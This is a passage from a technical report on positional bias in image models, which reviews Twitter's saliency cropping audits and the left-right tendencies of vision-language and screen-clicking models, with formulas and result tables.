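Here p(u) is the predicted probability that a fixation lands at u, and c(u) is how often viewers looked at u across the training set, whatever the picture showed. The weight w sets how strongly c(u) affects the prediction, and Z makes the probabilities add to 1. DeepGaze II, the 2016 model from which Twitter derived its cropping model, also has a separate center-bias term.

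With w = 1, the formula has the same form as the best possible score derived earlier for a saliency model. A lower weight can work better in practice because photographers tend to put their subjects in the middle. This means s(u) already accounts for some of the central fixations, and adding all of log c(u) would count them twice.

The center-bias term can also favor one side, because its values come from recorded fixations and nothing in the formula makes them symmetric. Suppose the left half of the frame receives 51.6% of fixations, the share estimated earlier for four seconds of viewing, and that the lean is the same at every distance from the middle. With w = 1, a face on the left then scores ln(0.516/0.484) = 0.064 higher than an equal face at the mirrored position on the right. Even this small lead would make argmax choose the left face every time. If the dataset contained only first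 eye movements, 71% of which went left in the same experiment, the lead would be 0.895.

A designer could avoid the left-right bias by replacing the recorded map with a Gaussian (a smooth, bell-shaped bump) centered on the midline. This would keep the center bias without favoring either side. When Kümmerer and colleagues adapt their model to a small set of pictures, they mix the recorded map with a centered Gaussian and a uniform map, which would reduce any left-right bias but not eliminate it.

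Cornia, Baraldi and colleagues (2018) built in center bias differently in *Predicting Human Eye Fixations via an LSTM-based Saliency Attentive Model*. Their network learns the position and width of 16 Gaussian maps, and later layers combine these maps with features extracted from the picture. A map's peak doesn't have to be on the midline, so this design can also learn a lean to one side. The lean would be harder to isolate than in DeepGaze II, because the later layers mix location with content, leaving no single term to inspect.

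### What the accuracy scores reward

Researchers compare saliency models using several scores, which treat center bias very differently. The oldest discussed here is AUC, the area under the curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen fixation has a higher value on the saliency map than a randomly chosen point in the same picture, with ties counting as half.

Predicting the center raises a map's AUC even if the map doesn't depend on the picture. Suppose 60% of fixations land in a central region that covers a quarter of the frame. A map that is 1 in this region and 0 everywhere else gets an AUC of 0.675, while a uniform map gets 0.5.

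Shuffled AUC removes this reward by taking the comparison points from fixations on other pictures, which also cluster in the center. The central map then scores 0.5, no better than the even map. A center bias can even lower a good model's score, because it gives the central comparison points higher values than real fixations near the border.

Information gain compares a model with a baseline by the probability that each gives to the actual fixations:

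IG = (1/N) Σ [log₂ p(xᵢ) − log₂ p₀(xᵢ)]

The sum runs over the N recorded fixations xᵢ, p is the model's probability and p₀ is the baseline's. Kümmerer and colleagues use center bias as the baseline, so the score measures what the model adds by using the image's content. In the example above, a map with the right share of fixations inside and outside the central region has an information gain of 0. The even map scores −0.40 bits per fixation because it leaves out viewers' center bias. The score penalizes a model for having too little or too much center bias.

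The difference between the scores matters most on datasets whose viewers looked mainly at the center. MIT300 and CAT2000 are both standard test sets for saliency models, and Kümmerer and colleagues report these results on them:

| Test set | Model | AUC | Shuffled AUC | Information gain (bits per fixation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT300 | DeepGaze II | 0.876 | 0.784 | 0.951 |
| CAT2000 | DeepGaze II | 0.864 | 0.650 | 0.084 |
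| CAT2000 | New model, settings averaged from other datasets | 0.871 | 0.689 | 0.203 |
| CAT2000 | New model, settings adapted to CAT2000 | 0.881 | 0.690 | 0.433 |

DeepGaze II does almost equally well on both test sets by AUC, but on CAT2000 it barely beats a map that ignores the picture when measured by information gain. Adapting the new model to CAT2000 more than doubled its information gain but left its shuffled AUC almost unchanged, which would be expected if much of the improvement came from a better center bias.

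None of these scores would reveal a slight lean to the left. If 51.6% of fixations are on the left, a map that encodes only this imbalance has an AUC of 0.508 and gains 0.0007 bits per fixation over an even map. By comparison, the new model averages a gain of 1.034 bits over center bias when trained on five datasets. Adding or removing the lean would therefore barely improve a developer's benchmark scores, even though the lean determines which face the model picks whenever two are otherwise equal.

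### Every dataset has its own habits

A saliency model also reproduces the effects of the conditions in which a laboratory recorded its viewers. Kümmerer and colleagues trained a separate model on each of five large datasets and tested it on the others. Information gain was more than 40% lower than with training on all five.

More varied training data did not solve the problem. Training on four datasets and testing on the fifth still left 58% of the loss. Fewer than 20 numbers in the model were then allowed to vary between datasets, while the other 26,460 trained parameters were left alone. Adapting those numbers to the new dataset closed 76% of the remaining gap.

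The adjustable numbers describe how people looked at the pictures rather than what the pictures showed. They set the shape and weight of the center bias, how widely fixations scatter around an object, how strongly viewers prefer the most attractive content, and how this depends on an object's size. On average, center bias and object size contributed about equally and accounted for much of the improvement. The preference for the most attractive content clearly depended on how long each picture was shown.

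Some experiments require viewers to start each trial by looking at a given point. Kümmerer and colleagues discarded this forced first fixation wherever a dataset included it, and they also filtered out an artifact they found in CAT2000. A model trained on unfiltered recordings could learn such features of the experiment as if they were human preferences.

The researchers also trained one model on all five datasets, using the same parameters for each. It did worse on every dataset than a model trained on that dataset alone, but the drop was smaller than when a model was tested on a dataset it hadn't been trained on. They suspect that the model identified which dataset a picture came from and adjusted its predictions, perhaps using the border signals in its features to compute a suitable center bias. If so, a network without a center-bias term can still produce a center bias from the traces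 that padding leaves near the edges.

These comparisons concern center bias and do not separate left from right. The lean to one side probably varies between datasets too, because it depends on viewing time and perhaps on the viewers' reading direction. Adaptation achieved nearly its full benefit with about 50 pictures and beat the averaged settings with only 5 to 10. But a sample that small could introduce an accidental lean. With 500 independent fixations, the measured share on the left will typically be off by about two percentage points, and by more if many fixations land on the same few objects.

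### How Twitter chose its crops

Twitter began using saliency to crop photographs in 2018. Before that, it used face detection, according to Prabhu and colleagues. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) explains that the company wanted more consistent photo sizes and more posts on the screen at once.

Yee and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, say the model was trained on three public datasets: CAT2000, SALICON and Judd and colleagues' collection, now known as MIT1003. CAT2000 and MIT1003 are also among the five datasets that Kümmerer and colleagues compared. Prabhu and colleagues point out that Twitter had also mentioned using some third-party saliency data to train the smaller network it deployed.

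Twitter needed a smaller network because the best saliency models were too slow to process every uploaded picture. Twitter's *Smart Auto Cropping of Images* adds that cropping doesn't require a prediction for every pixel. The engineers shrank DeepGaze II in two ways. In Fisher pruning, engineers remove the parts of a network that they estimate matter least to its accuracy. In distillation, a small network learns to reproduce the output of a large one, so it will also copy any center bias or left-right lean in the large network's saliency maps.

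For each picture, the program followed these steps:

1. The model scored a grid of points, and the program found the point with the highest score.
2. The program checked whether the left and right halves of the saliency map were nearly mirror images. If they were, it cropped to the center.
3. Otherwise, it cut either the width or the height to get the required shape and placed the crop around the highest point, shifting it where necessary to stay inside the picture.

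A picture 1,200 pixels wide and 400 high might contain two equally prominent faces, one 300 pixels from the left edge and the other 900. A full-height square preview is 400 pixels wide. It covers pixels 100 to 500 if the left face has the highest saliency score, and pixels 700 to 1,100 if the right face does. If the program classifies the saliency map as symmetric, the preview covers pixels 400 to 800 and may show only the wall between the faces.

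The symmetry check was coarse. It shrank the map to a 10 × 10 grid, compared the two sides and looked at the 95th percentile of the differences, so it could treat slightly different scores as equal. This would have protected some people from losing a near-tie because of their position. But a tester who used two identical faces and saw only the blank middle could not conclude that the model had no side preference, because the scores might still favor one side.

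### Twitter's own audits

Twitter tested the system for demographic bias before releasing it and found no racial or gender bias, according to its post *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020). The company ran 200 trials for each pair of groups. In each trial, it combined a face from each group in one picture, in random order, and recorded which face contained the point with the highest saliency score.

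A test of that size could easily miss a moderate preference. Even a model with no preference would choose a given group between about 43% and 57% of the time in 95 out of 100 tests of 200 trials each. In September 2020, users began posting pictures in which the preview seemed to favor White people over Black people, and the company examined the model again.

Yee and colleagues grouped photographs of celebrities from Wikidata, an open database, into Black women, Black men, White women and White men. For each of the six possible pairs of groups, they drew one photograph at random from each group, joined the two side by side and recorded which one contained the point with the highest saliency score. They repeated this 10,000 times per pair.

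In the example that Yee and colleagues single out, the model chose White women over Black men 63.5% of the time. Twitter's 2021 summary gives the other main results as differences from an even split. The model favored women over men by 8 percentage points and White people over Black people by 4 points. It favored White women over Black women by 7 points and White men over Black men by 2 points.

Yee and colleagues give a margin of error of one percentage point, but it covers only the random drawing of pairs. The collection contained 213 photographs of White women, so every comparison with them reused the same photographs many times. Another set of 213 photographs could change the result by more than a point.

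The researchers also ran two variations. In the first, they scaled all the photographs to the same height, which made no significant difference. In the second, the model scored each photograph separately, and the researchers compared the highest scores afterward. The preference for women remained, but the model now favored Black men over White men, and its preference for White women over Black women shrank.

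The model's score for a face therefore depends on what else is in the picture. Yee and colleagues speculate that contrast is the reason, because light skin stands out more against the dark backgrounds in most of the photographs. This explanation fits an earlier informal test in which the preference reversed on a plain white background. It does not fit the larger audit by Prabhu and colleagues, who put white space between the faces and still found a strong preference for White women on Twitter. Yee and colleagues did not test whether the recorded gaze in the training data contributed to the differences.

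### The same faces in three cropping programs

Prabhu and colleagues tested the cropping systems of Twitter, Google and Apple on the same pictures. They used photographs from the Chicago Faces Dataset, whose makers controlled the lighting, expression and clothing. Each picture was 583 pixels wide by 3,000 high, with one face at the top, another at the bottom and white space between them. The format copied a widely shared picture of Barack Obama and Senator Mitch McConnell.

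The researchers made 500 pictures for each pair of groups. The table shows how often the crop kept each face, with the first-named group's figure first. Google's remaining crops showed the blank middle of the picture. For Apple, the researchers combined the company's saliency model with Twitter's cropping rule.

| Pair | Twitter | Google | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men / Black women | 231 / 269 | 294 / 120 | 161 / 339 |
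| Black men / White men | 206 / 294 | 265 / 128 | 363 / 137 |
| Black men / White women | 52 / 448 | 299 / 99 | 389 / 111 |
| Black women / White men | 256 / 244 | 196 / 193 | 385 / 115 |
| Black women / White women | 91 / 409 | 209 / 180 | 396 / 104 |
| White men / White women | 149 / 351 | 287 / 119 | 317 / 183 |

Twitter's program kept White women over Black women 409 times to 91. Apple's saliency model led to almost the opposite result, 104 to 396. The pictures were the same, so the difference must come from the programs. How salient a face is evidently depends on the model used to measure it.

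Google's program cropped 17 to 22% of the pictures for each pair to the blank middle, cutting out both people. Prabhu and colleagues suspect that a rule like Twitter's symmetry check caused this, but Google had not published how its system worked.

Prabhu and colleagues also found that changing the picture's shape, lighting or background could radically change which group the crop kept more often. They warn that someone could exploit this to make a program look fair, or biased in whichever direction suited them. The 82% for White women over Black women therefore measures one layout with one set of faces, and is not an estimate of what happened across Twitter.

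Both audits also show how much the choice of pictures matters. Users had complained that Twitter's previews sometimes showed a woman's body instead of her face. Yee and colleagues checked 100 tall celebrity photographs of each gender and found that at most three crops missed the head. Prabhu and colleagues found such crops in 138 of 336 (41%) full-length photographs of women at red-carpet events. These photographs had backgrounds full of logos, and the model often gave a logo or an item of clothing the highest score. Both results can be correct, because a celebrity portrait rarely has a wall of logos behind it.

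### Which face was on which side?

Yee and colleagues compared groups in pictures joined side by side, while Prabhu and colleagues compared groups in pictures stacked vertically. Neither audit was designed to measure a preference for a side, but in either layout, a preference for one position can distort the comparison if members of one group always appear there.

Random placement prevents this. If each group is on the left in half the pictures, any advantage for the left helps both groups about equally. Twitter's first test used random placement. Yee and colleagues say they chose photographs at random, but not how they decided which one went on the left.

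Verő's *The Rich the Poor and the Attractive* weakly suggests that the published code kept the order fixed. Verő adapted Twitter's code to compare photographs of household objects from poorer and richer homes, and in all five of the report's example pictures, the object from the poorer home is on the left. If the order were random, all five would have the same arrangement about one time in 16. But Verő may have changed the order in the code or chosen the examples for clarity, so they don't show what Yee and colleagues did.

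A small side preference would be enough to affect the audit's smaller results. Suppose neither group's photographs have an advantage and the score differences between paired photographs follow a normal distribution. If one group is always on the left, and being on the left adds an advantage of one tenth of a standard deviation, the model will choose that group 54% of the time. This effect is as large as the overall racial difference that Twitter reported. If the model actually preferred the group on the right, the same effect would hide part of that preference.

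Position alone can't explain all the results. A fixed advantage for one side would give the group on that side about the same lead in every comparison, but the leads ranged from 2 to 13.5 percentage points. The gender result is the most secure because it remained when the model scored each photograph separately, so neither was on the left or right. The racial result changed in that test. Contrast with the neighboring photograph or a fixed order combined with a side preference could have caused the change.

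Two other observations suggest that any effect of position was modest. Yee and colleagues joined some photographs vertically instead of horizontally, inspected several of the saliency maps and saw only negligible differences in how the model scored each photograph. And if Verő's pictures did have a fixed order, the model still chose the left for some subjects, such as floors and ceilings, and the right for others, such as washing detergent. A strong side preference would have led the model to choose the same side for every subject, although a weak one could still have decided the close cases.

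Order also matters in the audit by Prabhu and colleagues, although the risk there is a preference for the top or bottom. They describe the groups as ordered pairs, with one face above the white space and the other below it, and do not mention shuffling them. The first-named group won all six comparisons on Google and five on Apple. On Twitter, the second-named group won five and nearly tied the sixth.

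If the first-named group was always at the top, a bias toward the top in Google's and Apple's systems, and toward the bottom in Twitter's, would push the results in these directions. Preferences between the groups could produce the same pattern, so the counts don't show that position played a part. Position is probably not the only cause, because Google's first-named group led by 3 pictures in one comparison and by 200 in another. Rerunning every picture with the two faces swapped would show whether position affected the results of either audit.

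### Users who exchanged the faces

Some Twitter users did swap the positions of the faces. The best-known post, from September 2020, contained two tall pictures of Obama and McConnell, one with Obama at the top and the other with McConnell at the top. Twitter's preview showed McConnell both times, so a preference for the top or bottom can't explain the choice.

This was better controlled than an audit with a fixed order, but it covered only two photographs, which differed in face shape and clothing as well as skin color. When Prabhu and colleagues ran the picture through Apple's saliency model, the most salient point was on McConnell's red tie. Other users tried to control for more of these differences. Masters of Media's *Who gets previewed?* (2020), a post on a University of Amsterdam blog, describes a test with two photographs of Michael Jackson, in which Twitter showed the one with lighter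 skin.

If two people in an image swap places and the model still chooses the same person, that doesn't prove the model ignores position, because a small advantage for one position changes the choice only when the two people's scores are close.

A small test on Facebook had the opposite outcome. Prabhu and colleagues uploaded two tall pictures, each with McConnell and Chuck Schumer, another American senator, at opposite ends, and looked at the previews in a phone's web browser. One preview showed Schumer and the other McConnell. Both showed the face at the top, so position seems to have determined the result. On a desktop computer and in Facebook's app, the previews of the same pictures showed the blank middle. The phone browser version may have cropped near the top without using a saliency model.

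All of these exchanges were between top and bottom. They are good evidence about what decided those crops, but they don't show whether Twitter's model preferred the left or the right.

### Why Twitter gave up automatic cropping

In October 2020, Twitter promised to rely less on automatic cropping and give users more control. It began testing full-size previews of photographs with standard proportions in March 2021 and introduced them for all users that May. Before posting, users could also see how their picture would appear. Very long or wide pictures were harder to display, because shrinking them to fit can make them unreadable.

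Yee and colleagues argue that even a model that chose every group equally often would take away people's control over how they appear. The meaning of a crop also depends on context that the model lacks. Cutting one person out of a picture of two engineers could suggest something different from cutting the same person out of a picture of two suspects. In its 2021 account, Twitter concluded that people should choose the crop themselves.

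There is still a reasonable case for saliency cropping. A site that receives many pictures can't have people crop each one by hand for every screen shape. Yee and colleagues cite research in which people recognized a picture's content faster from cropped previews than from uncropped ones, and preferred them to shrunken versions of the whole picture. They also assume that most pictures have one clearly salient region. In those pictures, a slight preference for one side would rarely change the crop. They think automatic cropping may be more suitable where the audience is small and the subject matter is less sensitive and less varied than on Twitter.

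Other ways of using the saliency map also have drawbacks. Averaging the positions of the highest-scoring points would avoid choosing one face over another, but with one face on each side, the average may fall on the empty space between them. Letting users choose the focal point gives them full control but adds a step for everyone who uploads a picture. Yee and colleagues also suggest a compromise, in which the program crops automatically when the highest-scoring points are close together and asks the user to confirm the crop when they are spread out. The user would then decide many of the cases in which a small advantage for the left or right could otherwise determine who stays in the frame.

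## Do vision-language models favor one side?

Several vision-language models favor one side in some tasks, but they don't all favor the same side. A tester can check a saliency model for a side preference directly in its map of scores. A vision-language model answers in words, so it can favor either the left side of the picture or just the word "left", and many tests don't distinguish between the two.

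These models usually have two main parts. A vision encoder, typically a vision transformer, turns the picture into tokens, each covering a small area. A language model then processes the question and these tokens, row by row from the upper left, to produce the answer. A left-right bias could arise in either part.

### Which picture a description starts with

Chaudhary, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Spatial Attention Bias in Vision-Language Models*, joined photographs of two objects side by side and asked models to describe the result. They made 50 pairs and also showed each one flipped, so every object appeared once on each side.

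When the prompt was just "Describe the image", Qwen2.5-VL-7B started with the left picture in 97% of cases. This is the paper's clearest evidence of a side preference, though the test covered only two models. A description has to start somewhere, so starting on the left isn't an error, but it would matter if a program used only the first object named or cut off long replies.

In a second test, seven models received two prompts for each image, one asking for a description from left to right and the other from right to left. The researchers called a case left-biased if the left-to-right reply was more than 60 characters longer than the right-to-left reply, and right-biased if it was more than 60 characters shorter.

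| Model | Left-to-right reply longer | Within 60 characters | Right-to-left reply longer | Average difference in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | 80% | 12% | 8% | +473 |
| InternVL3-8B | 77% | 18% | 5% | +394 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 39% | 47% | 14% | +81 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48% | 19% | 33% | +54 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 37% | 47% | 16% | +43 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 39% | 30% | 31% | +14 |
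| GPT-5 Nano | 14% | 77% | 9% | +3 |

The three proprietary models, at the bottom of the table, were more balanced than the two InternVL models. But the measure doesn't show which picture got the longer description. If a model writes 300 characters about each picture for the first prompt and 100 about each for the second, the difference is +400, even though the two descriptions were equally long both times. The models' word choice was also partly random, so two replies can easily differ by 60 characters, or about ten words. Chance alone could explain the difference between 39% and 31% for Claude 4.5 Haiku.

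Asking for a structured reply with a labeled slot for each picture reduced InternVL2-8B's share of left-biased cases from 80% to 47%, and its average difference from 473 to 34 characters. Because the result depended so much on the wording of the request, the 80% is weak evidence that the model favors the left side of an image.

The direction also changed with the material. On pairs of busy screenshots, such as inboxes and news feeds, GPT-5 Nano gave the longer reply to the right-to-left prompt in 67% of cases and to the left-to-right prompt in 24%. Claude 4.5 Haiku showed the opposite pattern, with 23% for the right-to-left prompt and 44% for the left-to-right prompt. Qwen2.5-VL-7B usually started with the left screenshot even when instructed to go from right to left.

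To test whether reading direction explains the left-first tendency, Chaudhary and colleagues repeated the "Describe the image" test with AIN, a model fine-tuned for Arabic. AIN also started on the left in 97% of cases, and they concluded that reading direction isn't the main cause. However, they acknowledge that AIN is a fine-tuned version of an existing model, so it could have kept the tendency from its earlier training. The paper gives the prompt in English, and an Arabic prompt might have produced a different order.

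The researchers also checked the annotation rules of PixMo and Visual Genome, two large collections of images with human descriptions. Neither set of rules included an instruction to start on the left, and PixMo annotators were asked to describe salient objects first. An explicit instruction is therefore an unlikely cause, but annotators could still have started on the left out of habit, as viewers in eye-tracking experiments often do. The researchers didn't count how often the descriptions begin on the left. They suggest the models' architecture is the cause, but their tests don't rule out reading direction or annotators' habits.

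### Moving one picture around a grid

Zhu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Vision Encoder*, tested whether a model understands a picture equally well wherever it appears. They placed a captioned picture in a 3 × 3 grid with eight unrelated ones and asked the model whether any picture in the grid matched the caption. They tested 10,000 pictures in each of the nine positions, for a total of 90,000 questions.

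Accuracy varied with position in every model, but by very different amounts. LLaVA-v1.6-7B scored between 65.9% and 77.8%, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B between 80.0% and 84.2%. If the paper numbers the positions row by row from the upper left, as is usual, Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 74.5% in the right column and 70.7% in the left, while the two columns differed by less than 1.5 points in each of the other six models. Most of the variation would then be between other parts of the grid.

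The researchers next looked for the part of the model that was responsible. They divided the grid into 400 small regions, covered one region at a time with white, and measured how much the model's score for its answer changed. The regions that showed the matching picture had the most influence wherever the picture was, so the models could evidently find it in any position.

To test the encoder, Zhu and colleagues placed each of 1,000 pictures in all nine positions on a white background and compared its caption with the features that reached the language model. The similarity hardly varied with position. They concluded that the encoder works about equally well everywhere and that the fault lies in the language model.

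One proposed explanation for this bias is a mismatch in attention between the image encoder and the language model. In the encoder, every patch can draw on all the others. Language models use causal attention, in which each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. The upper-left token therefore gets no information from the rest of the image at this stage, while the lower-right token can draw on all of it.

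This explanation has less support than the finding that the models can locate the picture. The white backgrounds contained no competing pictures, so the encoder had an easier task than in the original test. Accuracy also didn't rise or fall steadily along the token sequence, and causal attention should affect top and bottom more than left and right. A token in Qwen2.5-VL covers 28 × 28 pixels, so a grid 840 pixels wide has 30 tokens per row. Moving a picture from the left column to the right puts its tokens 20 places later in the sequence, while moving it from the top row to the bottom puts them 600 places later.

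The proposed remedy, called adaptive global context injection (AGCI), adds a summary of the whole image to each image token before the language model processes it. If vᵢ is a token and g is the average of all the image tokens, the new token is

vᵢ′ = vᵢ + λ[1 − cos(vᵢ, g)] g.

The cosine is 1 when the token points in the same direction as the average and smaller otherwise. With λ = 0.5, the value used for most models, a token with a cosine of 0.9 receives 0.05g, and one with a cosine of 0.2 receives 0.4g. Tokens with the least in common with the whole image thus receive the most context. The researchers fine-tuned each model on 10,000 examples to adapt it to the altered tokens.

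| Model | Average accuracy before | After | Variance across positions before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3n-E4B | 89.3% | 97.1% | 2.39 | 0.25 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 70.8% | 80.8% | 14.93 | 8.05 |
| InternVL3-8B | 84.0% | 85.5% | 2.82 | 2.56 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 72.5% | 78.4% | 5.98 | 3.45 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 82.5% | 89.6% | 1.54 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 82.0% | 83.1% | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 70.1% | 86.1% | 0.95 | 0.12 |

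(For Qwen3-VL-8B after the change, the paper prints an average of 87.44, but its nine scores average 78.44.)

Accuracy rose in all seven models and variance fell in six. But the grid always contained the matching picture, so the correct answer was always "yes". A model that had only become more likely to answer "yes" would also have scored higher, and its variance would have shrunk as its scores approached 100%. On POPE, a benchmark that also includes questions about absent objects, the five smaller models gained only 0.1 to 2.5 points.

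The comparison also doesn't separate the effects of the injection and the fine-tuning, because the altered models had both and the originals had neither. However, LLaVA's accuracy rose steadily as the researchers increased λ, which suggests that the injection contributed.

A lower variance doesn't guarantee a smaller difference between the sides. With the positions numbered row by row, Qwen3-VL's advantage in the right column shrank from 3.9 to 2.8 points, but LLaVA's advantage in the left column grew from 1.2 to 2.5.

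### Reversing the encoder's position code

Even if accuracy varies because of the language model, the information about which side is which could come from the encoder. Cui and colleagues tested this by changing the code that gives the encoder each patch's position. They reversed only the horizontal part of the code and left the pixels unchanged. With W columns numbered from 0, a patch in column w received the code for column W − 1 − w. In a grid of 36 columns, for example, a patch in column 5 received the code for column 30.

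If a cup is to the left of a plate, a model that relies on this code should now answer that the cup is on the right, as it would for a mirrored photograph. On the 383 left-right questions in CV-Bench, a benchmark of visual questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers after the edit matched its answers for the mirrored photographs 93.2% of the time, compared with 8.6% without the edit. Agreement after the edit was 89.6% for Qwen3-VL-4B and 84.3% for InternVL3-2B.

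Moving the code sideways by half the image's width flipped 78 to 84% of the answers that had been correct for both the original and the mirrored photograph. Because these questions have only two possible answers, disrupting the model could also flip many of them. But random rearrangements of the columns flipped 19 to 31 percentage points more answers when they reversed the order of the two objects than when they kept it, so the direction of the code matters, although part of the effect comes from disrupting it. The edit also lowered the accuracy of the two Qwen2.5-VL models by 16 and 18 points on counting questions, for which left and right don't matter.

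The researchers then left the encoder unchanged and reversed the order in which each row's tokens entered the language model. This changed at most 2.9% of the left-right answers in the four models they tested. If causal attention strongly favored one end of a row, the reversal should have had a larger effect. Causal attention is therefore probably not a major cause of left-right bias in these models, at least when they judge which of two objects is on the left.

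None of these edits measures a side preference. They show only how the models tell left from right.

### A preference for the word "left"

Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the model that answered "left" far too often, made 103 errors on left-right questions, for an accuracy of 73.1%. About 96 of those errors must have been "left" answers when the correct answer was "right".

To see whether the model favored the first option, Cui and colleagues swapped the order of the options. They looked at answers that had been correct for both orientations of the photograph. In the original order, with "left" first, reversing the position code flipped all of the "right" answers but only 62.2% of the "left" ones. With "left" second, it flipped all of the "right" answers and 68.7% of the "left" ones. The model's bias toward "left" therefore depends more on the word than on its place in the list.

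A blank image gives no information about where objects are, so a model's answer to a question about one is its default answer. In the study's three core models, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-2B, 64.3% of errors matched the answer to a blank image. This figure includes above-below errors as well as left-right ones. Many matches would occur by chance, because each question has only two options.

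If a model's default answer causes its errors, those errors should match the default more often than its correct answers do. On left-right questions, 93.2% of Qwen2.5-VL-3B's errors matched the default, compared with 62.5% of its correct answers. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the figures were 65.8% and 49.9%. Errors didn't match the default more often than correct answers did for InternVL3-2B on left-right questions, or for any of the three models on above-below questions. A default answer is therefore a good explanation for Qwen2.5-VL-3B's left-right errors, and perhaps for some of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's, but not for errors in general.

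A model biased toward the word "left" will tend to use it largely regardless of where the objects are in the picture. If a cup and a plate are both near the right edge, with the cup farther right, the model will still tend to describe the cup as being on the left. When searching for an odd digit, GPT-4o had to name the quarter it was in, so its tendency to choose right-hand quarters could be a bias toward either the words or the places.

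Swapping the objects in a question, such as asking where the plate is relative to the cup instead of where the cup is relative to the plate, should reverse the answer. But in the three core models, 64 to 93% of the wrong answers about left and right or above and below stayed the same after the swap. Some of these were default answers. In other cases, the model may have recognized the relation but attached it to the wrong object, or failed to locate one of the objects.

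Some evidence suggests that fixing such errors requires changing the language model. SpatialLadder, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B fine-tuned on spatial questions, scored 84.1% on CV-Bench's questions about relative position, compared with 76.1% for the original. Combining the original encoder with SpatialLadder's language model gave 85.3%, while combining SpatialLadder's encoder with the original language model gave 72.0%. These scores measure overall spatial accuracy, so they don't show that the preference for "left" went away. Cui and colleagues also cite research that traces a bias toward certain spatial words to the language side.

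### Weak zones on computer screens

Models that operate computers must find buttons and menus in screenshots and return the coordinates of a point to click. Since these answers don't contain the words "left" or "right", they show more directly how accuracy varies across the picture.

In *ScreenHaystack*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) placed three icons, one of them a red star, at each of 1,600 positions on ten screenshots, for a total of 48,000 tests per model. A click counted as correct if it landed on the icon. They used the same instructions and icons at every position and combined the results from all ten backgrounds, so most of the variation in accuracy should come from location.

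They call positions where a model does poorly its blind zones. To check whether these zones matter in real use, they compared each model's accuracy inside and outside the fifth of the screen where it was weakest, using ScreenSpot-Pro, a benchmark of screenshots from professional software.

| Model | Share of screen with icon accuracy below 80% | Location of weak zones | Accuracy on real targets outside weakest fifth | Inside |
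|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8% | Scattered | 52.9% | 36.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 46% | Band near the middle | 54.7% | 47.6% |
| GTA1-7B | 46% | Toward the right | 49.0% | 34.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 63% | Toward the right | 40.9% | 30.6% |
| UI-Venus-Ground-7B | 22% | Narrow vertical area | 50.7% | 41.9% |

GTA1 and UI-TARS thus have a side performance gap favoring the left. The results for the other three models show that a weak zone can be anywhere, and Qwen3-VL-32B even has one near the middle, where a center bias should help. Its weak zones were also far worse than those of the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B. In the parts of the screen where accuracy was below 80%, the larger model found only 19% of the icons, while the smaller one found 71%.

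To test whether real targets in weak zones are just harder to recognize, Li and colleagues shifted whole screenshots, with whatever moved off one edge reappearing at the opposite edge. Accuracy fell by an average of 17.6 points when a shift moved a target into a weak zone and rose by 8.1 points when it moved a target out. The largest drops were in GTA1 (30.2 points) and UI-TARS (28.8 points). Shifts that kept a target inside or outside the zones changed average accuracy by at most 0.6 points. This is strong evidence that location itself affects these models' accuracy.

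The clicks recorded in *GUI-Primitives* also lean left. They come from 19 models, including larger proprietary ones such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each pair of instructions used the same screenshot and two possible targets, and changing "left of" to "right of" switched which target was correct. Most clicks missed both targets, and even the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, hit the correct one in 31% of all the benchmark's tasks. But clicks landed on either target 2.7 times as often when the left one was correct. Of the clicks that hit a target, 97.2% were correct for "left of" and 71.7% for "right of", so the models sometimes clicked the left target when they should have clicked the right one, but rarely the reverse.

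This could reflect either the wording or the target's position, as could the higher scores for "left of" in the same benchmark. But a model biased toward targets on the left would also favor them when the instruction named the target without using "left" or "right".

### Which results implicate the training data?

In this group, only Li and colleagues changed where targets appeared in the training data and measured the effect. They fine-tuned two models to find an icon in synthetic screenshots but left out every example with the icon in certain places. One version of the data excluded a range of horizontal positions, another excluded a range of vertical positions, and a third excluded a region defined by both. They then tested the models on icons across the whole screen.

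Qwen3-VL-8B scored 94.4% with the horizontal gap and 95.3% with the vertical one, but only 77.4% with the combined gap. The smaller Phi-3.5-Vision scored 76.9%, 79.3% and 53.9%, respectively. Adding examples in the missing region raised the combined-gap scores to 94.1% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 82.2% for Phi-3.5-Vision. Uneven training data can therefore create a weak zone in a vision-language model, and adding the missing examples can largely remove it.

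These models had a more extreme gap in their data than ordinary training would leave, as did the detectors that Zheng and colleagues trained without examples from one half of the image. The weak zones of GTA1 and UI-TARS may have another cause, and the researchers couldn't check because most strong models of this kind have private or mixed training data. They tested two other explanations on Qwen3-VL and found that targets near the boundaries between image tokens weren't consistently harder, and that clicks in the weak zones didn't miss in a consistent direction.

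A second experiment used Click-100k, a real dataset of about 101,000 examples in which targets are unevenly distributed. After ordinary fine-tuning on it, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 59.5% on ScreenSpot-Pro. Adding examples with targets moved into the model's weak zones raised the score to 61.5%, while adding the same number with targets moved at random raised it to 60.4%. The advantage of about one point for targeted over random moves suggests that uneven coverage does some harm in practice, but not that it causes most errors.

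The other results are consistent with an explanation based on training data but don't test it. *GUI-Primitives* proposes the layout of most interfaces as the cause, but only as a hypothesis. The left-first descriptions that Chaudhary and colleagues found could come from training captions that start on the left, but checking this would require counting those captions. Zhu and colleagues attribute their result to causal attention and did not vary the positions of objects in training. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's preference for the word "left" may reflect how often "left" was the correct answer in its training questions, which is separate from where objects appeared in the images, so balancing object positions might not change it.

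## How can a side preference be measured and traced to its cause?

Tests for a side preference are best run in order of effort. The first needs only the annotations, and the next few need only a trained model. Finding the cause usually requires retraining the model.

### Counting the annotations

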